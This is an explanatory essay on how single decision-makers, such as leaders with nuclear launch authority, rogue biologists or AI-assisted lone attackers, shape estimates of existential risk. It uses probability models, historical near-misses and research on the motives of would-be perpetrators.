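# Individual decision-makers as drivers of catastrophic risk estimates

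## What does it mean for one person's decision to dominate a catastrophic risk?

Researchers try to estimate the likelihood of threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Each could lead to disaster through one person's decision, such as a president ordering a nuclear strike, a scientist releasing a pathogen or the head of a company deploying an unsafe AI system. The likelihood of disaster then depends partly on who that person is, what they know at the time and which rules apply. An analyst can model these factors explicitly or account for them implicitly in a single estimate.

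The clearest example is a head of state with minutes to judge a missile warning. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. It was about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile, and looked much like one on radar early in its flight. The scientists had arranged for neighbouring countries to receive notice a month before. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible attack to Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links a Russian president to the military command, for the first time. According to the US military's European Command, he reportedly had ten minutes from detection to decide. Russian observers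 soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russian airspace.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the rival accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, thought no moment of the missile age was more dangerous. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's strategic forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. He adds that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before retaliating. Podvig's account deserves more weight because he explains how the system would have handled a single missile, which the alarming accounts mostly don't. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how near the world came to war, but the alarming version is still a useful illustration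 of how one person could have only minutes to decide how to respond to a false warning.

### Catastrophe, probability and expected value

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. A nuclear war from which humanity recovers would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, so an estimate of existential risk from nuclear war needs a separate probability that humanity never recovers.

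Greaves also raises a puzzle about causation. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century on, to a permanent tyranny. The helper in a sense caused the tyranny, but nobody could have predicted it, and walking past might just as easily have led to one. If such decisions counted, everyone would be a driver of existential risk, so the term is useful only for decisions that someone could have foreseen would make catastrophe more likely.

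President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such an estimate can measure how strongly the available evidence supports the prediction, or it can describe the political situation itself, much as a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whatever anyone believes. The two can easily differ when the outcome depends on one person. If a president would never launch on a warning alone, the chance of such a launch is zero, but an analyst who cannot know this may reasonably put it at one in twenty.

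Annual risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a serious false warning reaching a leader, that the leader would answer 5 percent of such warnings with a full strike, and that half of such strikes would end in existential catastrophe. The annual risk is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the annual risk stays the same for a century, the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.9995^100, or about 95.1 percent.

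Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a century without the catastrophe has a value of 100 and a century with it has a value of 0, the expected value is 95.1. An arrangement that made such a strike impossible would raise the expected value to 100, so the arrangement would be worth 4.9 on these numbers.

### Sole authority, any one of many, and the deciding vote

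In the calculation, one leader has sole authority, meaning that he or she can order the action without anyone else's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president has this authority over American nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A leader with sole authority can cause the event or, by declining to give the order, prevent it. But declining only prevents the use of that leader's own arsenal, and nine countries have nuclear weapons.

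In an any-one-suffices case, many people can each cause the catastrophe alone. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines a planet of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that destroys everything. Each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The probability that all 500 avoid doing so is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent, so doom within the decade is almost certain. Each of these people can cause the catastrophe but can do almost nothing to prevent it, since 499 other buttons remain. Even well-meaning people in this position tend to take a harmful action too often, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Sole authority over nuclear weapons is partly a remedy for this. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman established it to limit what his generals could do.

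A group can also share the decision. On 27 October 1962, American forces were trying to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook their signals for an attack and called for the nuclear torpedo. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire it. In that account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, told Savitsky to calm down because the Americans were only signalling. Crew members' stories differ, but according to Peace News they agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind. Arkhipov avoided the question of his own role in a 1997 presentation that the National Security Archive has examined. Whatever he did, the consent requirement allowed him to block a launch but not to order one alone.

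### Measuring one person's share

One person's decision dominates a catastrophic risk if most of the estimated probability comes from scenarios in which that person makes that decision. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors measure this kind of contribution with Fussell-Vesely importance, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as an event's relative contribution to the calculated risk. The analyst sets the event's probability to zero, recalculates the risk, and finds the fraction by which it fell. For a person, the event is "this person takes the catastrophic decision", and the decision dominates if that fraction is more than half.

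The leader in the earlier example contributes 0.0005 to the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe. If all other routes, such as an unauthorised launch, contribute 0.0001, the total is 0.0006. Without the leader's decision, the risk would fall to 0.0001, so five sixths of it depends on one person's decision.

With Torres's 500 button-holders, by contrast, removing one person lowers the probability of doom in a decade only from 99.343 percent to 99.336 percent. No individual dominates, although the group accounts for all of the risk. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warns that the members of a group may look unimportant individually even when the group is important. One person can still dominate when any member could cause the catastrophe alone, but only by being far more dangerous than the others.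 If 499 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of pressing the button and the last has a 1 in 10 chance, removing the last person eliminates about 95 percent of the risk.

Shares of risk are harder to interpret when a group votes. If three officers must all agree, removing any one officer's consent removes the whole risk, so each has a share of 100 percent. The shares can total more than 100 percent because they overlap, as the leader's share does with that of the false warning. Because all three officers have the same share, the measure doesn't identify a deciding vote.

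Birnbaum importance, another measure in the NRC glossary, better captures whether one person's decision dominates a risk. It is the change in total risk as the probability of one event changes. If the other two officers are certain to agree, moving the third from certain refusal to certain consent raises the probability of firing from 0 to 1. If each of the other two would independently agree only one time in ten, the same change raises it from 0 to just 1 in 100. An officer's decision therefore affects the risk most when the others are likely to agree. In a committee that decides by majority, a member's vote matters most when the others are likely to split evenly.

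The two measures also distinguish the risk a post makes possible from the risk its current holder adds. A very cautious president may add almost nothing to this year's risk, even though a reckless successor could add a great deal.

Both describe an estimate, which can be incomplete. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cautioned that gaps in an assessment, including in its coverage of human performance, distort the apparent importance of everything else in it. For example, if an analyst leaves out unauthorised launches, the president will account for 100 percent of the estimated danger.

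### Chance, institutions and character

None of this explains why the person would choose catastrophe. There are three possible drivers, and the test for each is to change it, hold the others fixed and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose that the alarming version of 1995 is true and that Yeltsin had ordered a launch.

Chance was a driver if the same man under the same rules would have decided otherwise on another day or with other information. That seems likely. If the Norwegian notice had reached the radar crews, they would not have reported an attack, and if the crews had worked out the rocket's course two minutes sooner, he might have waited.

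Institutions were a driver if the same man, with the same information, would not have caused the catastrophe under different rules. Requiring a second official's consent would have prevented it if that official had refused. A firm rule against launching until warheads have exploded, of the kind Podvig describes, would also have prevented it.

We can test how much character matters by imagining a different person in the same post, with the same rules and the same ten minutes. This varies the decision-maker's type, a lasting disposition that fixes how likely that person is to take the catastrophic decision. A temper that a president brings to every crisis is part of type, while the effect of a bad night's sleep is chance. Torres shows how much type can matter by comparing two imagined worlds. In the first, almost every citizen has access to weapons that could destroy everything, but the citizens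 are peaceful. In the second, everyone is a psychopath, and a quarter of them have access to a single such weapon. The second world is riskier, even though it has far fewer weapons.

The imagined launch could pass all three tests at once. A prompt notice, a second signature or a calmer president would each have been enough to stop it, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause. Other cases are clearer. A president determined to strike whatever the radar showed would strike on another day too, so a different president would prevent the strike but better information would not. The tests can also be hard to tell apart. The lost notice was bad luck if such messages nearly always got through, and an institutional failure if nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

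The one-in-twenty figure in the earlier calculation could have more than one of these explanations. Every leader might launch on one false warning in twenty, or one leader in twenty might launch on any false warning while the rest never would.

### Intent, accepted risk and mistake

One person's decision can dominate a catastrophic risk whether or not that person intends the harm. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies the extinction risks that a small number of people could trigger according to what those people know and intend. The risk is malicious if they know of the harm and intend it. It is an accident risk if they foresee the possibility of harm but don't intend it, as when an engineered pathogen escapes despite precautions, or a technical fault or human error starts a nuclear war. It is an unseen risk if they have no idea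 that the activity could do such harm, which is most plausible with unprecedented technologies.

The accident category is too broad for individual decisions. A laboratory head who approves an experiment knowing it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a deadly pathogen accepts a known risk, while an officer who misreads a screen makes a mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would count both as accidents. But better information might have stopped the officer, and it would not have changed the decision of the laboratory head, who already knew the risk and thought it worth taking. Decisions made by people who didn't see the risk should also be classed as mistakes.

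A catastrophe counts as intentional only if the person meant to cause it, not just to perform the act that led to it. A president who answers a false alarm with a full strike means to launch the missiles, and may mean to kill millions, but does not mean to end civilisation. If the president knows that the strike might end civilisation, the decision combines a mistake about the warning with acceptance of that risk.

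Torres thinks few people would intend the whole catastrophe, because most violent causes can succeed only if humanity survives. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out everyone in it. The exceptions include apocalyptic believers who think that saving the world requires destroying it.

Mistakes, like intent, can reflect the kind of person making the decision rather than chance, since a hasty or overconfident person can make the same mistake repeatedly. Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and the avoidance of errors. If that is right, screening every malicious person out of a dangerous post would do nothing to keep out careless ones.

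## Does the danger come from many people with little power or a few with much?

A president with sole authority is dangerous because one order can do so much harm, while the 500 button-holders in Torres's example are dangerous mainly because there are so many of them. Nuclear weapons fit the first description, since few leaders command large arsenals. Researchers disagree about which description fits biotechnology, and the answer affects whether governments should worry more about thousands of people with some laboratory training or about a few states and large organisations.

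### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

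Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Without an explanation of the danger, his colleagues would have had little reason to stop publishing, but explaining it would have revealed the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the answer. Confiscating glass and batteries would have failed because some people would have hidden theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and curious people destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

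Bostrom calls the actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If the means of destruction are easy enough to obtain, a tiny residual is enough to cause catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people could make a bomb for this purpose and one in ten million of them would use it, which would mean 100 bombers. Laws and social disapproval might deter nearly everyone else, but few of those people would have used a bomb anyway.

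The paper's main hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability if a single incident would do more damage.

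Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below existential catastrophe. Killing 15 percent of the world's population would meet it, as would cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, each bomb would still destroy only one city, so civilisation would collapse only if many people separately decided to use one. A single person could do wider damage with a contagious disease, because it can spread far beyond the place where it was released. This is why the models that follow are mostly about biology.

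### How many people could do it, and how likely is each to try?

To turn the thought experiment into an estimate, an analyst needs to know how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to use those means. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) builds a model from these two quantities. Sotos, a physician, wanted to know whether biotechnology could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, but the model applies equally well to Earth.

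Let E be the number of actors who each have the means to end civilisation, and let P be the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that one actor refrains for a year is 1 − P. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is the value of y that makes this chance one half. Taking logarithms gives

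y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)).

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is about −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP) years. The cumulative risk reaches 1 percent after about 0.01/(EP) years, by the same reasoning.

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of at least 1,000 years then requires a P of at most 0.00035, or about one in 2,900 per year. The imaginary leader in the previous section, who added 0.0005 to the annual risk, would exceed that limit, and two such leaders would reduce the median to about 700 years.

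He then supposes that advances in biotechnology raise E to 10,000, and that each of these people has a P of only one in ten million. The risk of the end of civilisation reaches 1 percent after about ten years. The median is again about 700 years, because 10,000 × 0.0000001 and 2 × 0.0005 both equal 0.001. In this model, many people who are individually almost harmless can together be as dangerous as two powerful leaders.

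The two situations still call for different remedies. Each leader is 5,000 times as dangerous as each biologist, and removing one leader halves the risk, whereas removing one biologist lowers it by a ten-thousandth. Better screening of leaders might therefore help a great deal. With the biologists, only measures that affect thousands of people at once, such as better vaccines or restrictions on dangerous materials, would make much difference.

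The near-term risk can be serious even when the median time is long. Sotos calculates that civilisation reaches a 5 percent risk in less than a thirteenth of the median time. If E grows, the danger comes sooner, and growth of 1 percent a year reduces a median of 600 years to about 190.

Sotos also considers a future in which hospitals routinely tailor viruses to treat individual patients. He thinks this could give a million people the relevant skills. Keeping the risk to 1 percent per decade would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature makes impossible.

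These results are only as reliable as the values of E and P. To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles on "genetic techniques" published from 2008 to 2015. After he removed letters, news items and similar items, 585,004 articles remained, with 1,555,661 different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. He argues that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000, about one in eighteen of these frequent authors.

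Author counts overstate how many people are capable of causing a catastrophe. An author may have contributed only the statistics, and some people publish under more than one name. Sotos also defines E to require the whole capability, from obtaining a weapon to delivering it on a scale that ends civilisation, which is much more than expertise in genetics. He counts only two nuclear actors for this reason, although nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known. He also accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than his totals suggest.

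Practical skill is another obstacle. In the Combating Terrorism Center interview *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost by apprenticeship, and points out that having the recipe does not mean you can bake a soufflé. The PubMed search therefore measures the pool from which capable actors might come, and the number who could end civilisation with biotechnology today may well be zero.

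Sotos was generalising a 2013 model by Cooper, which assumed that everyone had access to dangerous technology. Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with an annual probability of one in ten million of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. They would launch about 1,000 attacks in the first year, yet with the population growing by 2 percent a year, humanity lasted 8,000 years on average. Presumably humanity survives so long only because a population that has collapsed contains fewer attackers and can regrow between attacks. Cooper counted humanity as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people remained, whereas Sotos's model stops at the first use of a civilisation-ending technology, so their figures measure very different outcomes.

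Both models treat the actors as independent. This is doubtful for the American and Russian leaders, because a crisis makes both more likely to launch. Sotos also gives every actor the same probability P, though people differ.

### Why weaker actors usually fail

In Sotos's model, a person either has the means or doesn't. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead give actors different amounts of power, roughly their resources and skill. An actor who wants to cause a biological catastrophe must complete a chain of steps, from having the idea to carrying it out without being caught, and failure at any step ends the attempt.

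The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply around the level of power that represents the step's difficulty, and approaches one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The number of likely perpetrators at each level of power is the number of actors at that level multiplied by their chance of completing every step. If all N steps are equally hard and the chance of completing each one is S, the chance of completing them all is S^N. A longer chain therefore reduces weak actors' chances proportionally far more than strong actors' chances.

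The balance between weak and strong actors can change quickly. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of completing any given step, ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance, and everyone tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
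| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |

According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the perpetrator of a biological catastrophe in the paper's model would probably be powerful, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps needed to cause a catastrophe falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

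In Sandberg and Nelson's model, graduate students and amateur biologists, as a class, pose most of the danger only if the steps are few or easy. Some later work reverses this result. For example, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) attributes to Sandberg and Nelson the view that this class poses most of the danger.

Montague's argument suggests that the danger comes from a few actors with much power. He thinks that finding out how a new organism would spread in the outside world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier stages of the work. Laboratory results are a poor guide to this because laboratories are designed to keep out the complications of the outside world. Only an actor with large resources who deliberately set out to do harm could get past this stage. If he is right, governments should spend less effort on controlling access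 to biotechnology and more on detecting large secret programmes. But he offers the argument as theory, without empirical data, and his estimate of the difficulty is a judgement.

Large programmes often fail too. The blogger eukaryote summarises a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. All of them produced little of military use despite enormous spending, partly because secrecy forced managers to rely on subordinates' reports that they could not easily check. Power therefore seems to increase the chance of success less than a model's smooth curves suggest.

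The table's bigger problem is that it assumes everybody tries once, when the danger depends on willingness as well as capability. A government has a lot to lose from a global epidemic, while an individual bent on destruction may have nothing to lose. If the strong actors in the example were 100 times less likely to try, their expected successes over five steps would fall from 5.9 to 0.059. The weak actors would then account for most of the danger, even with a long chain.

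### Who would want to end humanity?

Torres suggests testing motive by asking whether a person would press a button that instantly killed every human being. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) summarises Torres's later survey of people who might. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, states that its mission is to extinguish humanity. Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia, believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war. Ellison is a weaker example because he wanted the war for what would follow it.

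Some people might also end humanity out of compassion. Negative utilitarians hold that morality should aim to minimise suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to call for killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Few people outside philosophy departments hold the view, but FJehn connects a related ideology, efilism, with the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs.

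These cases show that some people wish for human extinction, but nobody knows how many others share the wish or how many of those who express it would act. Fewer people wish for extinction than for widespread destruction. Torres notes that Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs through the post in a campaign against industrial society, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

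In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) looked for groups with both the will and the means to destroy humanity and found none. Some groups had the motive, but their ambition "has historically vastly outweighed their capability" (abstract). Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it plausible that a group with both could appear in future.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe a route to catastrophe that needs much less power. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, terrorists might sabotage the mission to deflect it. They call such people existential spoilers. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, the long chain of steps helps the spoiler, who only has to make one step fail while others must complete them all. The danger is hypothetical because no such mission is under way, but it is an exception to the rule that long chains favour powerful actors.

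Researchers most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, interviewed members after the attack, some of them in prison. According to FJehn, he found that members expected outside forces to cause a nuclear apocalypse, which they hoped to survive. They wanted to rebuild the world afterwards and to hold power in Japan. Writers on existential risk, by contrast, have often treated the cult as a group that wanted to kill everyone.

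Members who speak after such a crime have reasons to play down their aims, and followers may not have known everything their leader intended. Still, Juergensmeyer's interviews are better evidence than the cult's apocalyptic rhetoric. FJehn also cites Meggitt, who warns that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false positives. Groups such as the Islamic State have talked about the end times to recruit members or gain bargaining power, and have taken up or dropped such talk as their fortunes changed.

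This is only limited comfort, because the doomsday button test would miss people who want to kill nearly everyone else but would not press a button that killed them too. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s that wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Its founders, like the members of Aum, expected to survive, but killing nearly everyone could easily end civilisation for good, even if they planned to rebuild it.

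### What the rarity of attacks can show

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from the rarity of mass-casualty attacks that very few people both want to kill on a huge scale and can. The record looks reassuring. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* uses a database that contained only 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. jefftk (2023) notes in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that the deadliest terrorist attack of any kind, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, while the Black Death killed at least 75 million.

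The record of past attacks can yield a probability of extinction if large attacks are assumed to follow the same pattern as small ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a power law for chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack with ten times as many deaths is about three times less likely. The chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that large has a one-in-ten chance of eventually leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 0.0000014, or about one in 700,000.

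In Sotos's example with 10,000 actors, the annual risk is one in 1,000, which is 700 times the extrapolated risk. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the future. The extrapolation is based on the assumption that attackers' abilities will stay roughly the same, and the paper itself calls the method naive. Sotos assumes that a new technology gives thousands of people an ability that no terrorist has ever had.

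The rarity of attacks is evidence about E and P together and can't easily separate them. Perhaps almost nobody wants to kill on such a scale, which is Pinker's explanation. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that attacks have been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Both explanations fit the record, but they lead to opposite predictions about what happens when the technology spreads.

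The record is a weak test of P. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the highest probability still compatible with this, at the usual 95 percent level, is about 3/n. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 1.56 million authors Sotos counted could have ended civilisation in each of the eight years he searched. That would make about 12.4 million trials, and the survival of civilisation would show only that P was probably below about one in four million. Sotos's illustrative P, one in ten million, is well below that limit. If hardly any of the authors had the ability, as is likely, the record is almost no evidence of what they would do with it.

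Sotos's P covers mistakes, mental illness and unsafe designs as well as malice, so the search for people who want to end humanity estimates only one part of it. P can also change. FJehn cites research by Stevens and Banducci on British elections suggesting that extremism may rise when people feel threatened. If so, a single crisis could make many people more dangerous at the same time.

### Kemp's case against large institutions

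Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the attention to disturbed individuals is misplaced. *Agents of doom*, a notice from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies have a common source in "secretive, unchecked, power". The Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* reports that he blames a very small number of wealthy groups, such as the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He rejects the idea that humanity as a whole, or human nature, creates these threats.

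FJehn points out that the United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of all nuclear weapons, six countries hold 80 percent of fossil fuel reserves, and only a few companies can afford the electricity and computing power that the most advanced AI systems require. None of these countries or companies wants to end the world. In FJehn's view, they accept the danger because of profit and competition, which makes them more like the laboratory head who knowingly approves a risky experiment than like a terrorist.

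This is a strong argument about who creates the means of destruction, but it is less conclusive about who accounts for the probability of an existential catastrophe. A country with 90 percent of the warheads is not necessarily responsible for 90 percent of the nuclear risk, since a country with a smaller arsenal in a more volatile region might be more likely to start a war. A large share of carbon dioxide emissions is also weak evidence about the chance that climate change will permanently destroy humanity's future.

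Blaming an institution can also obscure the role of an individual within it. Under sole authority, an institution builds the arsenal but one person can decide to use it, which is why some researchers worry about leaders with narcissistic or sadistic traits. An employee with access to a dangerous laboratory is also hard to classify, since they may have the motives of a lone attacker and much of the power of an institution, which has already completed most of the steps needed for an attack.

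Kemp's critics can reply that technology spreads, so a capability that only a large institution has today may be within reach of a small group in twenty years. Esvelt (2022), a biochemist, argues that agents capable of causing pandemics will be far more accessible than nuclear weapons. Bostrom's story of Szilard suggests that secrecy would be a poor defence, because other scientists tend to make the same discovery.

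But some capabilities spread slowly. Bostrom notes that more than 70 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Knowledge of the physics spread quickly, but the materials remained hard to produce. Whether biotechnology spreads as slowly depends on whether it has an equally hard step. Montague thinks it has one, while Esvelt disagrees, or at least thinks the step won't stay hard. On present evidence, Kemp is probably right about today's risks, but his argument is much weaker as a forecast.

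### Does AI help lone attackers?

AI could make weaker actors more capable, and in Sandberg and Nelson's model the effect depends on how many steps it helps them with. The 10,000 weak actors in the earlier example each have a 10 percent chance at each of five steps, which gives 0.1 expected successes. If AI doubled their chance at only one step, that number would rise to 0.2, still far below the strong actors' 5.9. If it doubled their chance at all five, the number would rise 32-fold, to 3.2.

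An AI system that answers biology questions well may help with only some of the steps in an attack. The attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and the practical skill that Endy describes. A good test would therefore compare what untrained people can do with and without AI across all the steps. AI also helps governments and large organisations, including those that work on vaccines and detecting outbreaks, so better tools for everyone need not favour the attacker.

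The most specific estimate comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It estimates that AI assistance could raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. At constant rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century would rise from about 14 percent to about 63 percent. The higher figures assume that AI gives attackers effective help, and they are not evidence that it already does.

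Most epidemics would also fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 of these epidemics permanently ended civilisation, the higher figure would mean an annual existential risk of one in 100,000. The risk from the imaginary president in the previous section would be fifty times as high. On these numbers, AI assistance to lone attackers could be an urgent public health problem without being one of the largest existential risks.

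Some specialists think the lone attacker already receives too much attention. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-developed the risk chain model. They welcome AI companies' interest in pandemics but object that it centres on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Their objection fits Nelson's earlier result that a powerful actor remains the more likely perpetrator as long as the risk chain is long.

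The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) judges large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It thinks policymakers have underrated the risk from the routine work of well-intentioned scientists.

Keeping weapons materials and knowledge away from states may be impossible. NTI (2024), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects such controls to work poorly against governments that have money and their own legitimate research programmes. It concludes that changing what governments want is the better approach, but finds much less research on how to do this for biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

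## How does the estimate change if the danger lies in chance, character or institutions?

Two analysts who agree that this year's risk of catastrophe is 1 percent can still disagree widely about the next 50 years if they attribute the risk to different causes. Luck changes from year to year, while a leader's character and an institution's rules tend to last.

### The same first year, different half-centuries

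Three hypothetical worlds each have a first-year risk of 1 percent, a figure used only for illustration. In one, the danger lies in chance, and each year carries an independent 1 percent probability of a false warning so convincing that any leader would launch. The probability of surviving 50 years is 0.99^50, or 60.5 percent.

In another world, a single leader stays in office for all 50 years. There is a 1 percent chance that this leader is the type who causes the catastrophe at once; otherwise, he or she never will. No risk remains after the first year, so the probability of surviving 50 years is 99 percent.

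The remaining world has the same two types of leader, but a new leader takes office every five years. Civilisation has to survive ten leaders, each with a 1 percent chance of being the dangerous type, so its probability of survival is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent.

| Source of the 1 percent risk | Survival for 1 year | Survival for 10 years | Survival for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance every year | 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
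| One lasting leader of unknown type | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A new leader every five years | 99% | 98.0% | 90.4% |

A lasting flaw in an institution affects the estimate in the same way as a flaw in a leader who never leaves office. Suppose a new command system has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that launches every missile in the system's first year. Replacing the leader would not change that risk, but replacing the system would bring a new 1 percent chance of such a fault.

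Assumptions about how risk changes over time matter just as much in more elaborate models. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three accounts of how the risk develops. The median estimates ranged from about 1 to about 49 percent, and almost all of the spread came from the choice of account. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for such a long period mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

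### Do differences between people make survival less likely?

Sotos thought his model was optimistic because it gave everyone the same probability of ending civilisation. He argued that, for any given average, differences between people would only make survival less likely. His extreme example was someone who acquires the technology specifically to end civilisation. That person's probability is 1, so civilisation ends at once, even if everyone else is harmless.

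Sotos is right if the probabilities are fixed and the analyst knows the mix. Suppose two leaders each pose a 1 percent annual risk of ending civilisation. The probability that neither does so in a given year is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent. If one leader poses no risk and the other poses a 2 percent risk, the average risk is the same but the probability falls to 1 × 0.98, or 98 percent. This follows from the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, which implies that non-negative numbers with a given average have the largest product when they are equal.

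The difference is tiny here, and even after 50 years the figures are 36.6 and 36.4 percent. It can be much larger when somebody is very dangerous. If 100 people each have a 1 percent chance of acting that year, civilisation has a 36.6 percent chance of surviving it, but no chance if 99 of them are harmless and the last is certain to act.

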